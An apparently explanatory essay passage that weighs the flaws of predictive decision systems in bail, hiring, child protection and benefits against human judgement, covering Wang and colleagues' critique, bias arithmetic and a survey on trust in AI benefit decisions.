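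To test the second premise, they looked for the seven flaws in eight important systems, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. The evidence was often only partial because developers disclosed little or few researchers had studied the system.

The next table gives an example of each flaw and considers whether it affects people too.

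| Flaw | Example | Does it affect human judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | A student is likely to drop out because of a move to another city, so extra tutoring won't help | Less, because a tutor can ask why the student is leaving |
| The target is not what was wanted | A company hires people who will sell a lot but are rude to customers | Somewhat, though a manager can weigh several qualities |
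| Training cases differ from new ones | A bail tool is used where violent reoffending is over ten times rarer than in its training data | Yes, since people also generalise from past cases |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | People with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS | Yes |
| Error rates differ between groups | Unequal base rates lead to unequal false positive rates | Yes, because the theorem applies to any method |
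| Decisions are hard to challenge | Defendants cannot correct the information that COMPAS uses | It depends on whether the person must give reasons |
| People game the measure | Defendants can guess the best answers to COMPAS's questions about their attitudes | Yes, since applicants rehearse for interviews |

The first flaw is a serious problem for algorithms. Wang and colleagues describe a model that learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. These patients returned less often only because staff sent them to intensive care, so a hospital that treated them as low risk could have endangered them. A doctor would be much less likely to make that mistake.

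It also limits the New York bail study, where the only choices were jail and release. A court could instead help people to turn up, for instance by sending reminders. Predicting who will miss court is less useful if a cheap reminder would get those people to attend.

Other objections apply to people at least as much. If outcomes are hard to predict, a judge will struggle to predict them too. The objection that a court should never detain anyone because of a prediction also applies to a judge who jails someone based on a hunch about what they will do.

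The fourth premise is also a doubtful basis for choosing between a system and a person, because a system may fall short of its developer's claims and still be better than the official it replaces. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, conceding that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. They also say that the standard should be lower for a travel advert than for a decision to jail someone.

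However, the alternative to an AI system may be a simple rule rather than human judgement. In their example, a state replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. The state expects to license 10% more teenagers and have 15% fewer accidents among them. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are refused more often. Families also can no longer know in advance when a child will be able to drive. The age limit is crude, but everyone can understand it and plan around it.

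Simple rules can also be nearly as accurate as complex models. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, a model with two inputs performed about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. For scarce goods such as college places, they suggest choosing at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A developer who compares a complex model only with an unaided judge therefore leaves out some of the strongest alternatives.

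### Whether the same bias is worse in a machine

Suppose 1,000 officials each decide 100 applications, half of them from each of two equally qualified groups. Every official rejects 20% of the first group and 30% of the second. A computer system that decided all 100,000 applications at those rates would do the same harm as the officials combined, which is 5,000 extra rejections in the second group.

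The system's bias would be easier to prove. The test statistic used in hiring audits would be 36.5 for the system but only 1.2 for a single official, a value that could easily arise by chance. Pooling the officials' records could reveal the same overall gap, but correcting it would mean changing the behaviour of 1,000 people instead of one program.

On the other hand, a single system will make the same mistake about an applicant every time, as can happen when employers share a hiring vendor, and a faulty update can affect everyone at once. So one biased system is easier to correct than many biased officials, but it can do more harm to particular people before anyone corrects it.

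Human and automated decisions can also differ in how easy they are to challenge. To challenge a decision, people need to know the reason for it, see the data held about them and have someone review mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that none of the eight systems they examined seemed to offer this adequately, and argue that doing so would use up much of the money that automation saves. That is a strong objection to promises of cheap automation, but an agency could still keep a system and pay for appeals. Human decisions are not always easier to challenge, since an employer who rejects someone after an interview may never say why.

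Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting, for example eight weeks, for a human official to decide a benefit claim and getting a faster decision from AI with a 5–30% higher risk of a wrongful rejection. Many would give up a little accuracy for speed, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant than non-recipients to accept AI.

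Non-recipients also overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling participants they could appeal to a human official increased trust only slightly. In Britain, many said they would prefer a human caseworker even if AI were equally fast and accurate.

The choices were hypothetical, and distrust of AI does not prove that caseworkers treat claimants better. But if an agency asked the general public how many extra wrongful rejections they would accept in exchange for faster decisions, most of the answers would come from people who did not need the money. Only about one in five people in the American sample, which matched the national population, was receiving benefits.
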